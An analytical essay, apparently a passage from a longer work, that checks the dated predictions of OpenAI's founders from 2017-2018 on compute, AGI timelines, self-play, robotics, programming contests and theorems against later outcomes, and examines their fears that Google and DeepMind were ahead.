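Sutskever argued that hardware would be decisive, and he wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 GPUs instead of 600. They would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also hoped for exclusive access to new chips. One supplier had told OpenAI it could build a four-chip card within two years, and a start-up called Cerebras had a design he thought was far better, if it was real.

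The request makes it less clear what was supposed to grow tenfold. The requested increase would give a laboratory more than eight times as much compute without any improvement in the chips. Sutskever predicted that hardware would become ten times faster each year, but most of the recent progress he described had come from using more hardware at once.

Ten months later, an OpenAI study did find that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Better chips contributed, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and warned that cost would eventually limit this growth.

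We can check the $10 billion against these figures. Suppose the largest run in 2017 used $5 million of hardware. A $10 billion machine would cost 2,000 times as much. To reach the 10,000-fold increase that Sutskever expected by 2021, chips would have had to deliver only five times as much computing per dollar, which is close to what the slow rate in the table gives. So his date for the hardware could have come true without a revolution in chips if somebody had been willing to spend $10 billion on one machine within four years, at a time when OpenAI's leaders were asking for $12 million.

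If chips by themselves had improved 10,000 times, on the other hand, a $5 million machine would have been enough in 2021, and the $10 billion would be hard to explain. Perhaps he meant the $10 billion as a generous upper limit, or thought AGI might need much more compute than the minimum that would make it possible. The two numbers don't seem to come from one worked-out model.

The rapid growth in compute used for the largest training runs may also have been close to its end when he wrote. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that this compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the earlier trend implied about ten doublings.

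### Would the algorithms follow?

Even with unlimited hardware, Sutskever's forecast depends on researchers finding several missing ideas in two to four years. His evidence was the history of neural networks, an old idea that began to work decades later, once hardware was fast enough. For AGI, the hardware would have to come first and the ideas soon after. One can therefore accept his account of neural networks and still doubt that faster computers would help researchers discover how to make a system curious.

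Sutskever would presumably reply that researchers can't tell a good idea from a bad one until they try it at sufficient scale. He made this point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled that some people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could give only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. With bigger computers, they might have shown that the ideas worked. So perhaps some of the ideas missing in 2017 were already in old papers and needed better hardware to test them. But the memo gives no reason to think this was true for any of the four questions on its list.

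The comparison with a particle accelerator has a similar weakness. It holds only if physicists lack data rather than theories, and would recognise the answer when the machine produced it. But when the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, it confirmed an idea that theorists had proposed nearly fifty years earlier, and it has not revealed what dark matter is. Nobody has built an accelerator big enough to explain the universe, so the claim that physicists would "quickly" succeed with one is a guess, and the comparison illustrates Sutskever's belief about AI without adding evidence for it.

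A better test was available the same month as the June update, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind later language models such as GPT-4. By OpenAI's estimates, training it took about as much compute as training Sutskever's 2014 translation system, while a large production translation system from the same period took nearly 900 times as much. The hardware needed for this breakthrough had therefore existed for about three years before anyone had the idea.

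That counts against the view that hardware sets the limit on what researchers can find. Yet a three-year delay also falls within Sutskever's range of two to four years, so the case could be read as support for his estimate of how long ideas take once the machines exist. But it concerns only one idea, and he listed four missing abilities. If each needed its own discovery and some depended on others, the delays could add up. The transformer also didn't show its full value at a small scale. When Patel suggested in 2025 that people adopted it because it kept working as compute increased, Sutskever agreed.

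By then his views had shifted somewhat from the memo. He told Patel that AlexNet had used two GPUs and the transformer no more than 64, and that it was "far from obvious" that research needs the largest computers. Each opinion suited his position at the time, since OpenAI wanted more GPUs in 2017, and in 2025 he ran a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with less money than its main rivals. He also said that AI models still generalise "dramatically worse than people", a problem close to the last question on his 2017 list. He now expected a system that could learn as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. That standard may differ from what he meant by AGI in 2017, but even the low end of the range is only slightly shorter than the memo's six to eight years.

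The memo contains another confident prediction, which is a small sign of how to read his others. Under the week's progress, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August, again using the word "will". Adversarial examples are images with slight changes that make a neural network misidentify them, and researchers were still struggling with them years later.

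### The bet on self-play

Apart from his assumption about hardware, Sutskever expected researchers to find the algorithm through competition among many AIs. A reader in 2017 might have agreed that compute was about to explode and still doubted that AIs in a simulated world would learn anything useful outside it. An AI can fight or outwit an opponent without knowing how to read or what a contract is. Even if the pressure to outsmart equals has no upper limit, as Sutskever had argued in June, an AI could keep getting better at a contest without getting better at everything, and he gave no argument for why one would lead to the other. Brockman, who shared his faith in self-play, counted Dota and DeepMind's Go program as validation, though both results came from games.

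Two of the people involved later judged the approach too limited. Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the field's years of training AIs on games had been "a misstep", one that early OpenAI shared. He argued that a system that acts in the world first needs the knowledge and internal representations that a language model gets from huge amounts of text. He said he had always been a bit suspicious of games as a route to AGI, but he was recalling this in October 2025, after language models had succeeded.

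Sutskever told Patel the next month that self-play had interested him because it offered a way to create models from compute alone, without data. But he said the form researchers had used was "too narrow" and good only for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought self-play had survived in other forms, such as giving one model an incentive to find mistakes in another's work.

Sutskever had tied his "two to four further years" to experiments of this kind, so someone who doubted the method had little reason to accept the estimate. Still, these later opinions don't show that the 2017 timeline was unreasonable. Researchers could have reached AGI on the same dates by another route, and a forecaster can be right about the growth of compute but wrong about how people will use it.

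### From ideas to compute

Sutskever's view had changed considerably since February 2016, when he ranked top people above big clusters in a reply to Musk. He still thought ideas were missing, and in both emails he mentioned the problem of carrying knowledge from one task to another. He had singled out language as a weakness in 2016 but did not list it in 2017. The main change was in his account of where ideas come from. He now called fast computers "a necessary ingredient", thought their absence might explain every past failure, and expected the ideas to arrive once researchers had enough computing power.

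Sutskever tied the missing ideas to hardware, which let him give dates for both. The forecast looks more precise than his caution of 2016, but the precision comes from the hardware. The ideas were still uncertain, because he was assuming that the search for them would take two to four years.

Sutskever also still believed that people mattered. In the same memo, he asks to expand OpenAI's staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 because the laboratory was now short of "smart people trying out ideas". Hiring more researchers would not help much if hardware alone determined what they could discover, so he evidently thought both were scarce.

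Karpathy went further in January 2018, in an email proposing to attach OpenAI to Tesla. He strongly suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He wrote that compute, data and infrastructure had driven most progress in AI, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He added that any laboratory could copy a published algorithm almost at once, and that an algorithm without scale was "inert".

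Both men drew on the same history of old ideas that worked on new machines. Sutskever inferred that better hardware would let people find the remaining ideas. Karpathy thought it possible that no essential ideas remained to be found, and that someone could reach AGI by running roughly the known methods on a large enough computer. In that case, Sutskever's forecast would no longer include two to four years of searching, and its earliest date would be 2021.

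Karpathy didn't draw that conclusion, and "possibly" leaves plenty of room for doubt. The emphasis on compute also suited his proposal, since OpenAI would need Tesla's money more if AGI depended on scale. Still, his email shows that Sutskever's memo was not the most extreme view in this small group. Karpathy, who knew the work well, was willing to consider that the hard part might be paying for the computers.

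## How the dated predictions turned out

Between June 2017 and December 2018, OpenAI's founders made more than a dozen dated technical predictions. Nearly all of the dates have passed, and most were too early. Of the four achievements Sutskever expected by July 2020, one had arguably happened by then, two came about six years late, and one still hasn't happened.

| Made | Prediction | Deadline | Result at the deadline | By December 2026 |
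|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Sutskever: OpenAI solves one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | Missed | Met in August 2017 |
| June 2017 | Sutskever: a robot hand does one of three difficult tricks | December 2017 | Missed | Met in October 2019 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: adversarial examples completely solved | August 2017 | Missed | Not met |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Missed | Not met |
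| July 2017 | Sutskever: AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed | Met in 2026 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: AIs consistently win programming contests | July 2020 | Missed | Met in 2026 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Arguable | Met by November 2022 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: no AI passes the Turing test yet | July 2020 | Correct | An AI passed a version in 2025 |
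| July 2017 | Sutskever: hardware becomes ten times faster each year | 2021 or 2022 | Missed | Not met |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: AGI possible | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | No by the Charter's definition; arguably yes for written tasks | The same |
| January 2018 | Brockman: safety solved in broad strokes | January 2021 | Missed | Not met |
| January 2018 | Brockman: 900 staff | End of 2020 | Missed | Met after 2023 |
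| January 2018 | Brockman: AGI can happen within ten years | January 2028 | Not yet due | Open by the Charter's definition; arguably met for written tasks |
| December 2018 | Altman: AI writes short stories | End of 2019 | Met | Met |
| December 2018 | Altman: a good dialogue bot | End of 2019 | Missed | Met by November 2022 |

### Promises for the next few months

On 12 June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would solve one-on-one Dota in a month. A month later, the bot could beat a strong test player but lost to people who played unconventionally. In a 20 July email published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he reported that unconventional strategies no longer worked and that the bot was on track to beat all humans in another month. OpenAI says it beat the world's best players on 11 August, which was a month later than he had predicted in June and nine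 days earlier than he had predicted in July. But he was wrong about the unconventional strategies. OpenAI let visitors to that summer's Dota championship try to beat the bot by any means, and its post *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of trick that worked.

The robot hand took much longer. In the June email, Sutskever promised that within six months a physical hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. On 20 July he said it would solve the cube in September. In December 2018, Altman was planning to demonstrate all three in early 2019. In October 2019, 22 months after the original deadline, OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. It succeeded only 60% of the time, and 20% on the hardest scrambles. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network had to turn them without dropping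 the cube.

Sutskever's promise about adversarial examples did worst. Eight days after making it, he announced in his next update that the laboratory had made an adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. That was good research, but it made the problem look harder. The following February, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences that a leading conference had accepted, and broke six completely and one partly (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). Nobody has published a complete defence since.

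Altman's predictions of December 2018 were more modest and somewhat more accurate. He planned a final Dota tournament on an "unrestricted game" for the first quarter of 2019. OpenAI's five-player system beat the reigning world champions on 13 April, two weeks late, but the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. He also hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories within the year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model whose best-known sample was a short news story about English-speaking unicorns. OpenAI said the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, which is enough to count the prediction as met. The "good dialogue bot" he hoped for in the same sentence did not appear until ChatGPT, in November 2022.

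Of two less formal predictions, one came true and the other did not. Zilis reported in April 2018 that OpenAI thought it would soon beat Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game that most learning systems played badly because it gives so few rewards. By the end of October, OpenAI had a system that scored above the human average without being trained on examples of human play. Karpathy, in his plan for OpenAI to join Tesla, assumed a working self-driving system in two or three years, by early 2021 at the latest. Tesla's test version of October 2020 still needed a driver ready to take over, although Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that month. Karpathy's estimate also assumed help from OpenAI that Tesla never got, so it is hard to judge him by it.

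### Brockman's plans for 2020

Brockman claimed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety in broad strokes by the end of January 2021. The best evidence against this came from Sutskever. In July 2023, he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment* and wrote that "we don't have a solution" for controlling an AI much smarter than people. They gave themselves four years to find one. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a mathematical result, it still listed the alignment of very intelligent systems among the challenges it felt an urgent need to understand.

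In 2017 OpenAI published early work on training AI from human preferences, an approach it later used to make ChatGPT follow instructions. This could fit Brockman's phrase "broad strokes" if he meant a general approach and not a finished method. But OpenAI's chief scientist did not expect the approach to work on more capable systems, so it hardly solves the problem Brockman was describing when he wrote in the same email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

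Brockman's hiring plan began well. A draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 put the new company's staff at around 100. But OpenAI still had only about 770 employees in November 2023. However, the targets were part of a request for a much larger budget, which Musk did not provide, so they are better evidence of how fast Brockman wanted to move than of his ability to predict.

### What Sutskever expected by July 2020

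The robotics prediction is the easiest to judge. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, said the reason was that other areas had much more data to learn from. Robots have improved since, but the field is not "completely solved", because people still do most of the world's cooking, cleaning, nursing and building.

Sutskever wrote that AI should "solve a long-standing unproven theorem". Taken literally, this prediction had already come true in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns, since he was arguing about what faster hardware would do for neural networks.

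No neural network had done anything comparable by July 2020. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. In the best known arrangements, which were based on a square grid, the number of such pairs grew only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the maximum was *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small contradicts the conjecture, because it does not shrink as *n* grows.

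OpenAI described this as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. But the model disproved Erdős's conjecture, so the conjecture was never a theorem. Several experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer, because such proofs usually need new insights that are useful elsewhere.

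Larger results followed within months. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and wrote it out in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

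The Riemann proof fits Sutskever's wording best, because most mathematicians already believed the result but nobody had proved it. However, that proof was a collaboration, while a model working alone produced the unit distance result. Counting either one, his prediction came true in 2026, about six years late.

Programming contests have a clearer record because they happen every year. In 2024, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. In 2025, it reached gold-medal level and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

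At the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it first. The best human team solved 11, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025). Google's Gemini solved 10, including one that no university team solved, and would have placed second among those teams (Lin and Cheng, 2025).

OpenAI's models were not yet winning such contests consistently. Two months earlier, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten OpenAI's model in the division where contestants seek the best answer they can find to an open-ended problem. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the other division, which asks for exact answers to mathematically hard problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world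 coding competition* (2026). An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later beat more than 800 other entrants to win one of AtCoder's regular contests, using $1,300 of computing.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the Tokyo finals. For one division the organisers had chosen an open-ended problem that they hoped would favour humans, and Dębiak guessed that people would need at least several more days to match the AI's score. In the other, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists could solve, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the runner-up. Understanding AI wrote that people had probably had their last realistic chance of winning such a contest. The word "consistently" seems fair from that point, six years after Sutskever's deadline.

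Chatbots were closer to his schedule. In January 2020 Google researchers described their chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They asked judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, and people averaged 86%. A generous reader would call that convincing, and the paper came out six months before the deadline. But Google did not let the public use Meena, and most people first encountered a convincing chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

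Sutskever was right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by July 2020. In that test, a judge talks to a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges had five minutes to chat with both at once. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. A longer test with expert judges would be harder, but no chatbot had come close to that result in 2020.

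### Chips, training compute and the $10 billion

Sutskever had some reason to be optimistic about new chip designs. Nvidia's P100, a leading chip for neural networks when he wrote, could do about 21 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the lower-precision kind that suits neural networks. Two months earlier, Nvidia had announced its successor, the V100, which could do about 125 trillion, almost six times as many, using circuits built for neural networks.

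The next generation brought a much smaller gain. Nvidia's A100, its best chip in July 2021, could do about 312 trillion such operations a second, which was 15 times the P100's speed but only 2.5 times the V100's. Sutskever had expected a 10,000-fold improvement. Over a longer period, *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, Epoch AI, 2023) found that chip performance at a given precision doubled about every 2.3 years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold improvement takes about 31 years. Cerebras, the start-up that Sutskever had hoped was "real", unveiled a chip the size of a dinner plate in August 2019, but it did not change the general rate.

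The compute laboratories used for their largest training runs grew much faster than chip speed. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found that it grew 4-5x per year from 2010 onwards (*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, 2024). That is less than half the rate Sutskever forecast for hardware, but much closer to his forecast than the growth in chip speed was.

If his argument was about the size of experiments, whoever paid for them, then the measured growth of four to five times a year can replace his own guess. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes between 5.7 and 6.6 years, and so arrives between spring 2023 and spring 2024 instead of in July 2021. Adding his two to four years of searching for an algorithm gives AGI between 2025 and 2028, which many forecasters in 2026 would still consider early but not absurd. However, the growth rate is an average, since growth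 was slow for a few years after 2018, and he never said that 10,000 times was enough.

Sutskever's claim that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware cannot be checked until people agree that someone has built it, but the largest AI computer was nearing that cost in early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, estimated that the largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware. The cost of the leading machine had been doubling every year, which would take it past $10 billion before the end of 2025. OpenAI and its partners had by then announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The plan suggests that OpenAI no longer thought $10 billion would be enough for what it wanted to do, but it doesn't refute Sutskever, because much of the money pays for serving customers rather than for training.

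### Whether AGI arrived on time

Whether the AGI dates were right depends on the definition of AGI, because AI in December 2026 is far better than people at some things and much worse at others. The Charter's definition is strict, requiring that AGI outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By this standard, AGI did not arrive in the years 2023 to 2025 and has not arrived since. Employers still pay people to do most work, including most office work, which they would have little reason to do if an AI could do it better without supervision.

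The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk on 2 April 2018 was slightly less demanding. It referred to most economically valuable "creative" work, but OpenAI removed "creative" before publishing it. Under the draft's wording, an AI could qualify without being able to do manual work such as bricklaying, so the case for AGI in 2026 would be stronger, though "creative" is even harder to define than "valuable".

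A looser definition would count any single general-purpose system that matches an ordinary adult at most tasks that people can set and answer in writing. By the end of 2025, the claim that such a system existed was at least defensible. GPT-5 alone solved 11 of the 12 problems at the university programming finals, and AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Under this definition, the predicted window was right, unless AGI had arrived before it with GPT-4, as Musk later alleged.

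Sutskever would probably reject the looser definition. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI models resemble a student who does well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours. He expected a student who does well after 100 hours to have the better career. If he is right, contest results overstate how capable a model is at everything else. His new estimate of 5 to 20 years for an AI that learns like a person also implies that he didn't think anyone had built one. The forum post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* complains that he offered no evidence for those numbers, which makes them harder to check than the 2017 forecast.

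The looser definition also relies heavily on hindsight. Nobody in 2017 had much reason to limit AGI to written tasks, and Sutskever expected robotics to be completely solved before AGI arrived, so the AGI he had in mind could presumably do physical work. The strict score is therefore fairer for him, though he gave 2023 to 2025 as the earliest dates, not the most likely ones. His hardware prediction for 2021 was more clearly wrong than his AGI prediction for 2025.

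Brockman's ten years run until the end of January 2028, so the question is open for another 14 months under the Charter's definition of AGI. Under the looser definition, AGI has already happened. Even if AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline, that would not prove him wrong, since he wrote only that it "can" happen. Expectations have moved in his direction. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence was beginning when AI solved the Riemann hypothesis.

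### Right results from an unexpected method

Language models, not systems that came from self-play, eventually fulfilled Sutskever's predictions about chatbots, contests and theorems. These models first learn by predicting text that people have written. Across his June and July emails, language appears among his routes to AGI only as something that competing agents might invent for themselves.

He was right to expect that generality would matter. OpenAI did not train its models specifically for the 2025 university finals, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was not built specifically for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that OpenAI used for Dota, also returned in a different form. Google used it to train Gemini to reason about some of the hardest known programming problems, with feedback based on whether its answers were right rather than on play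 against an equally strong opponent. A model that had already learned a great deal from text could improve a lot from this kind of practice, but a Dota system that started from nothing could not have done so outside the game.

Much of the computing was also done during the contest itself, a stage that the memo did not mention. Sutskever had described overnight experiments for training a system. OpenAI's entry in Tokyo combined a model similar to one the company was about to sell with a small program that let it use far more compute on each problem. It failed repeatedly on one of the hardest problems before solving it after about three hours. Sutskever was right in general that more compute would produce better answers, but some of the gain came from running a finished model for longer.

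He also gave all the achievements he predicted the same deadline, but they arrived years apart, with robotics last. Training text was plentiful and cheap, unlike records of robots handling objects. Self-play in simulation could not fully make up for the shortage of robot data, because a simulated hand does not behave exactly like a real one. By December 2018 Altman had started to notice where data was plentiful. He told Musk about "fast progress on language" and hoped that unsupervised learning would lead to models that could "do hard things", which is closer to what happened than anything in the memo.

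### How much the record reveals about forecasting skill

Almost all the wrong predictions were too early. Dota took two months instead of the one Sutskever predicted, the robot hand took 28 months instead of six, and contests and theorems took about nine years instead of three. If AGI also took three times as long as the six to eight years he predicted, it would arrive between 2035 and 2041. That is only an illustration, because one person's forecasts need not all slip by the same factor, and it leaves out robotics and adversarial examples, where the delays are continuing.

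Sutskever's prediction about mathematics was too early, but probably closer than the typical expert's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017), published two months before the memo, surveyed 352 AI researchers. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Their median estimate for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, was about 34 years, or around 2050. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the typical expert was probably more than 20 years too late on mathematics, while Sutskever was six years too early. On robotics, the experts' more cautious forecasts look more accurate than his.

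This comparison makes him look good, but it rests on very few independent facts. AI got better at chatting, winning contests and proving theorems because language models improved, so these are closer to one success than to three. The founders also rarely gave probabilities, so there is no way to check whether things they called 70% likely happened 70% of the time. Musk did put the chance that DeepMind would succeed within about three years at more than 10%. DeepMind didn't succeed, but that is only weak evidence against his estimate, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

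Whose emails became public matters at least as much as how many survive. People read Sutskever's forecast because OpenAI later built ChatGPT and its founders sued one another. Other researchers in 2017 may have made equally bold predictions about methods that failed, but no court has had a reason to publish their emails. When many people make confident predictions about where a technology is going, some will be roughly right even if none of them could have known.

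## The belief that Google and DeepMind were ahead

The founders rarely wrote down when they expected AGI, but they often wrote about who might build it first. From 2015 they feared it would be Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Their evidence ranged from rumours to estimates of rivals' hardware, and by January 2018 they disagreed about how to tell who was ahead.

### Early fears, 2015 and 2016

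When Altman told Musk in May 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, he gave no evidence that Google was close. The essay *Book review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that Musk had invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it, and turned against Hassabis in 2014 after losing to Google. Musk probably knew more about DeepMind than most outsiders, but he was also a disappointed bidder. According to The Verge, he suggested in November 2015 that the new laboratory be called "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

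On 11 December, the day OpenAI was due to announce itself, Altman told Musk that DeepMind planned to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message as a sign that DeepMind didn't welcome the competition. Altman also wrote that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a major AI conference, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That afternoon Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds.

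Altman was repeating something he had heard, and pay figures that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 make DeepMind look less threatening. One researcher had an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind and thought he could get $300,000. OpenAI was by then paying its founding team $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator. Facebook had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million, and Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. DeepMind may have tried to keep people from joining OpenAI, but its offer was not the highest on Brockman's list.

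Musk replied to these figures on 22 February, three days after suggesting that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would soon pass 10%. He wanted OpenAI to pay more, because without the best people it would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought it might win because of its "major progress" and the talent of its staff. Four weeks earlier, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, a result many researchers had expected to take another decade. Musk therefore had good evidence that DeepMind was moving fast, at least in games. He offered no evidence for his view of its philosophy, which was an opinion about Hassabis's intentions.

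In December 2016 Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". He thought that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high". This email is better evidence of his beliefs than most of the others, because he wasn't using it to pressure OpenAI's staff or bargain with them. He may have wanted to create urgency at Neuralink, but he could have done that without criticizing a laboratory he was funding.

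He was right about the difference in size. According to The Verge's summary, OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue. Karpathy later estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million that year, not counting compute.

### Google's GPUs and China's plan

In his July 2017 memo, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wrote that Brain had produced impressive results over the previous year because it had "an order of magnitude or two" more GPUs than anyone else, meaning 10 to 100 times as many. But by his estimates, Brain had only five to seven times as many as Facebook.

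The source of the estimates is unclear. Sutskever had worked at Google until 2015 and presumably still knew people there, but he introduced one detail with "apparently", and he was using the numbers to ask for more GPUs. The true gap may have been larger, because a count of GPUs leaves out TPUs, the chips Google had designed for neural networks.

The totals are a poor guide to how many GPUs one researcher could use, however. Sutskever wrote that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 GPUs, apparently with no questions asked. OpenAI's 600 came to about 11 for each of its 55 employees, so a DeepMind researcher had less than five times as many as the average OpenAI employee, even though Brain had 167 times as many as OpenAI in total. With the 5,000 GPUs and 80 staff that Sutskever wanted by January 2018, OpenAI would have had about 62 GPUs per person, more than DeepMind's usual allowance.

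This average understates Google's advantage in large experiments, which Sutskever thought produced nearly all progress. DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, more than eight times OpenAI's total. But Sutskever had also heard that work at Brain used up the quotas of people at DeepMind. The two laboratories were competing for the same machines, even though the founders often wrote of "DeepMind/Google" as a single opponent.

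The founders also worried that China would try to obtain OpenAI's work. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about Beijing's plan to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman replied "100% agreed" and sent his plan, whose last step was a government project.

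Musk was worried about theft, which assumes that OpenAI would have something worth stealing. Neither man estimated how good Chinese laboratories were or how soon they might build AGI. The Chinese government's 2030 target was for leadership in AI generally. China hardly comes up again in the published emails. The founders could have discussed it more in person, but nothing suggests that they saw China as a competitor on the level of Google.

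### The dispute of January 2018

On 31 January 2018, about seven months after joining Tesla, Karpathy sent Musk a chart showing how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, and how many the conference had accepted. Google had submitted 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy wrote that Google was "dominating", but he warned that paper counts were "an imperfect measure" because some companies might not make publishing a priority.

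Musk forwarded the chart to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman 42 minutes later without repeating the warning. He told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without "immediate and dramatic action" everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The only solutions he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both. He said expanding OpenAI would take far more donations and a stronger board. He refused to support a plan to raise money by selling a new cryptocurrency because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

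He then asked Karpathy what made sense. Karpathy replied just before midnight that DeepMind's running costs, about $250 million in 2016, had perhaps grown to $500 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could easily afford DeepMind even if DeepMind brought in no revenue. Google also had Brain and other research groups, its own chips, and TensorFlow, a widely used program for building neural networks.

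OpenAI, by contrast, was "burning cash", and Karpathy thought its funding model could never reach the scale needed to compete. He thought publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford. Becoming a business might attract investors, but building a product would take a long time and draw attention away from research. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla instead. He thought companies such as Apple or Amazon would be a bad fit because of "incompatible company DNA".

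Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small, though not zero.

Musk announced "certain failure" about ten hours before Karpathy set out the financial case by email, so he can't have based that verdict on the email. Karpathy had suggested the Tesla plan to him before, and they may well have discussed money then. But Musk had already told his Neuralink associates in 2016 that OpenAI was not catching up, so the chart probably confirmed what he believed and gave him an occasion to say it.

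Both men also worked for the company that stood to gain from their conclusion, and Musk had helped cause the weakness he described at OpenAI. When he hired Karpathy away from OpenAI in June 2017, he wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". That August he told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. This doesn't make him wrong about Google's strength, but he was predicting that OpenAI would fail when its chances depended partly on his own actions.

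Brockman replied to Musk at 10:56 p.m., an hour before Karpathy made the argument about money. He agreed that OpenAI had to "change trajectory" but rejected papers as a measure of its standing, writing, "We don't encourage paper writing." He expected OpenAI to have the most accepted papers per person submitting but gave no figures to support that.

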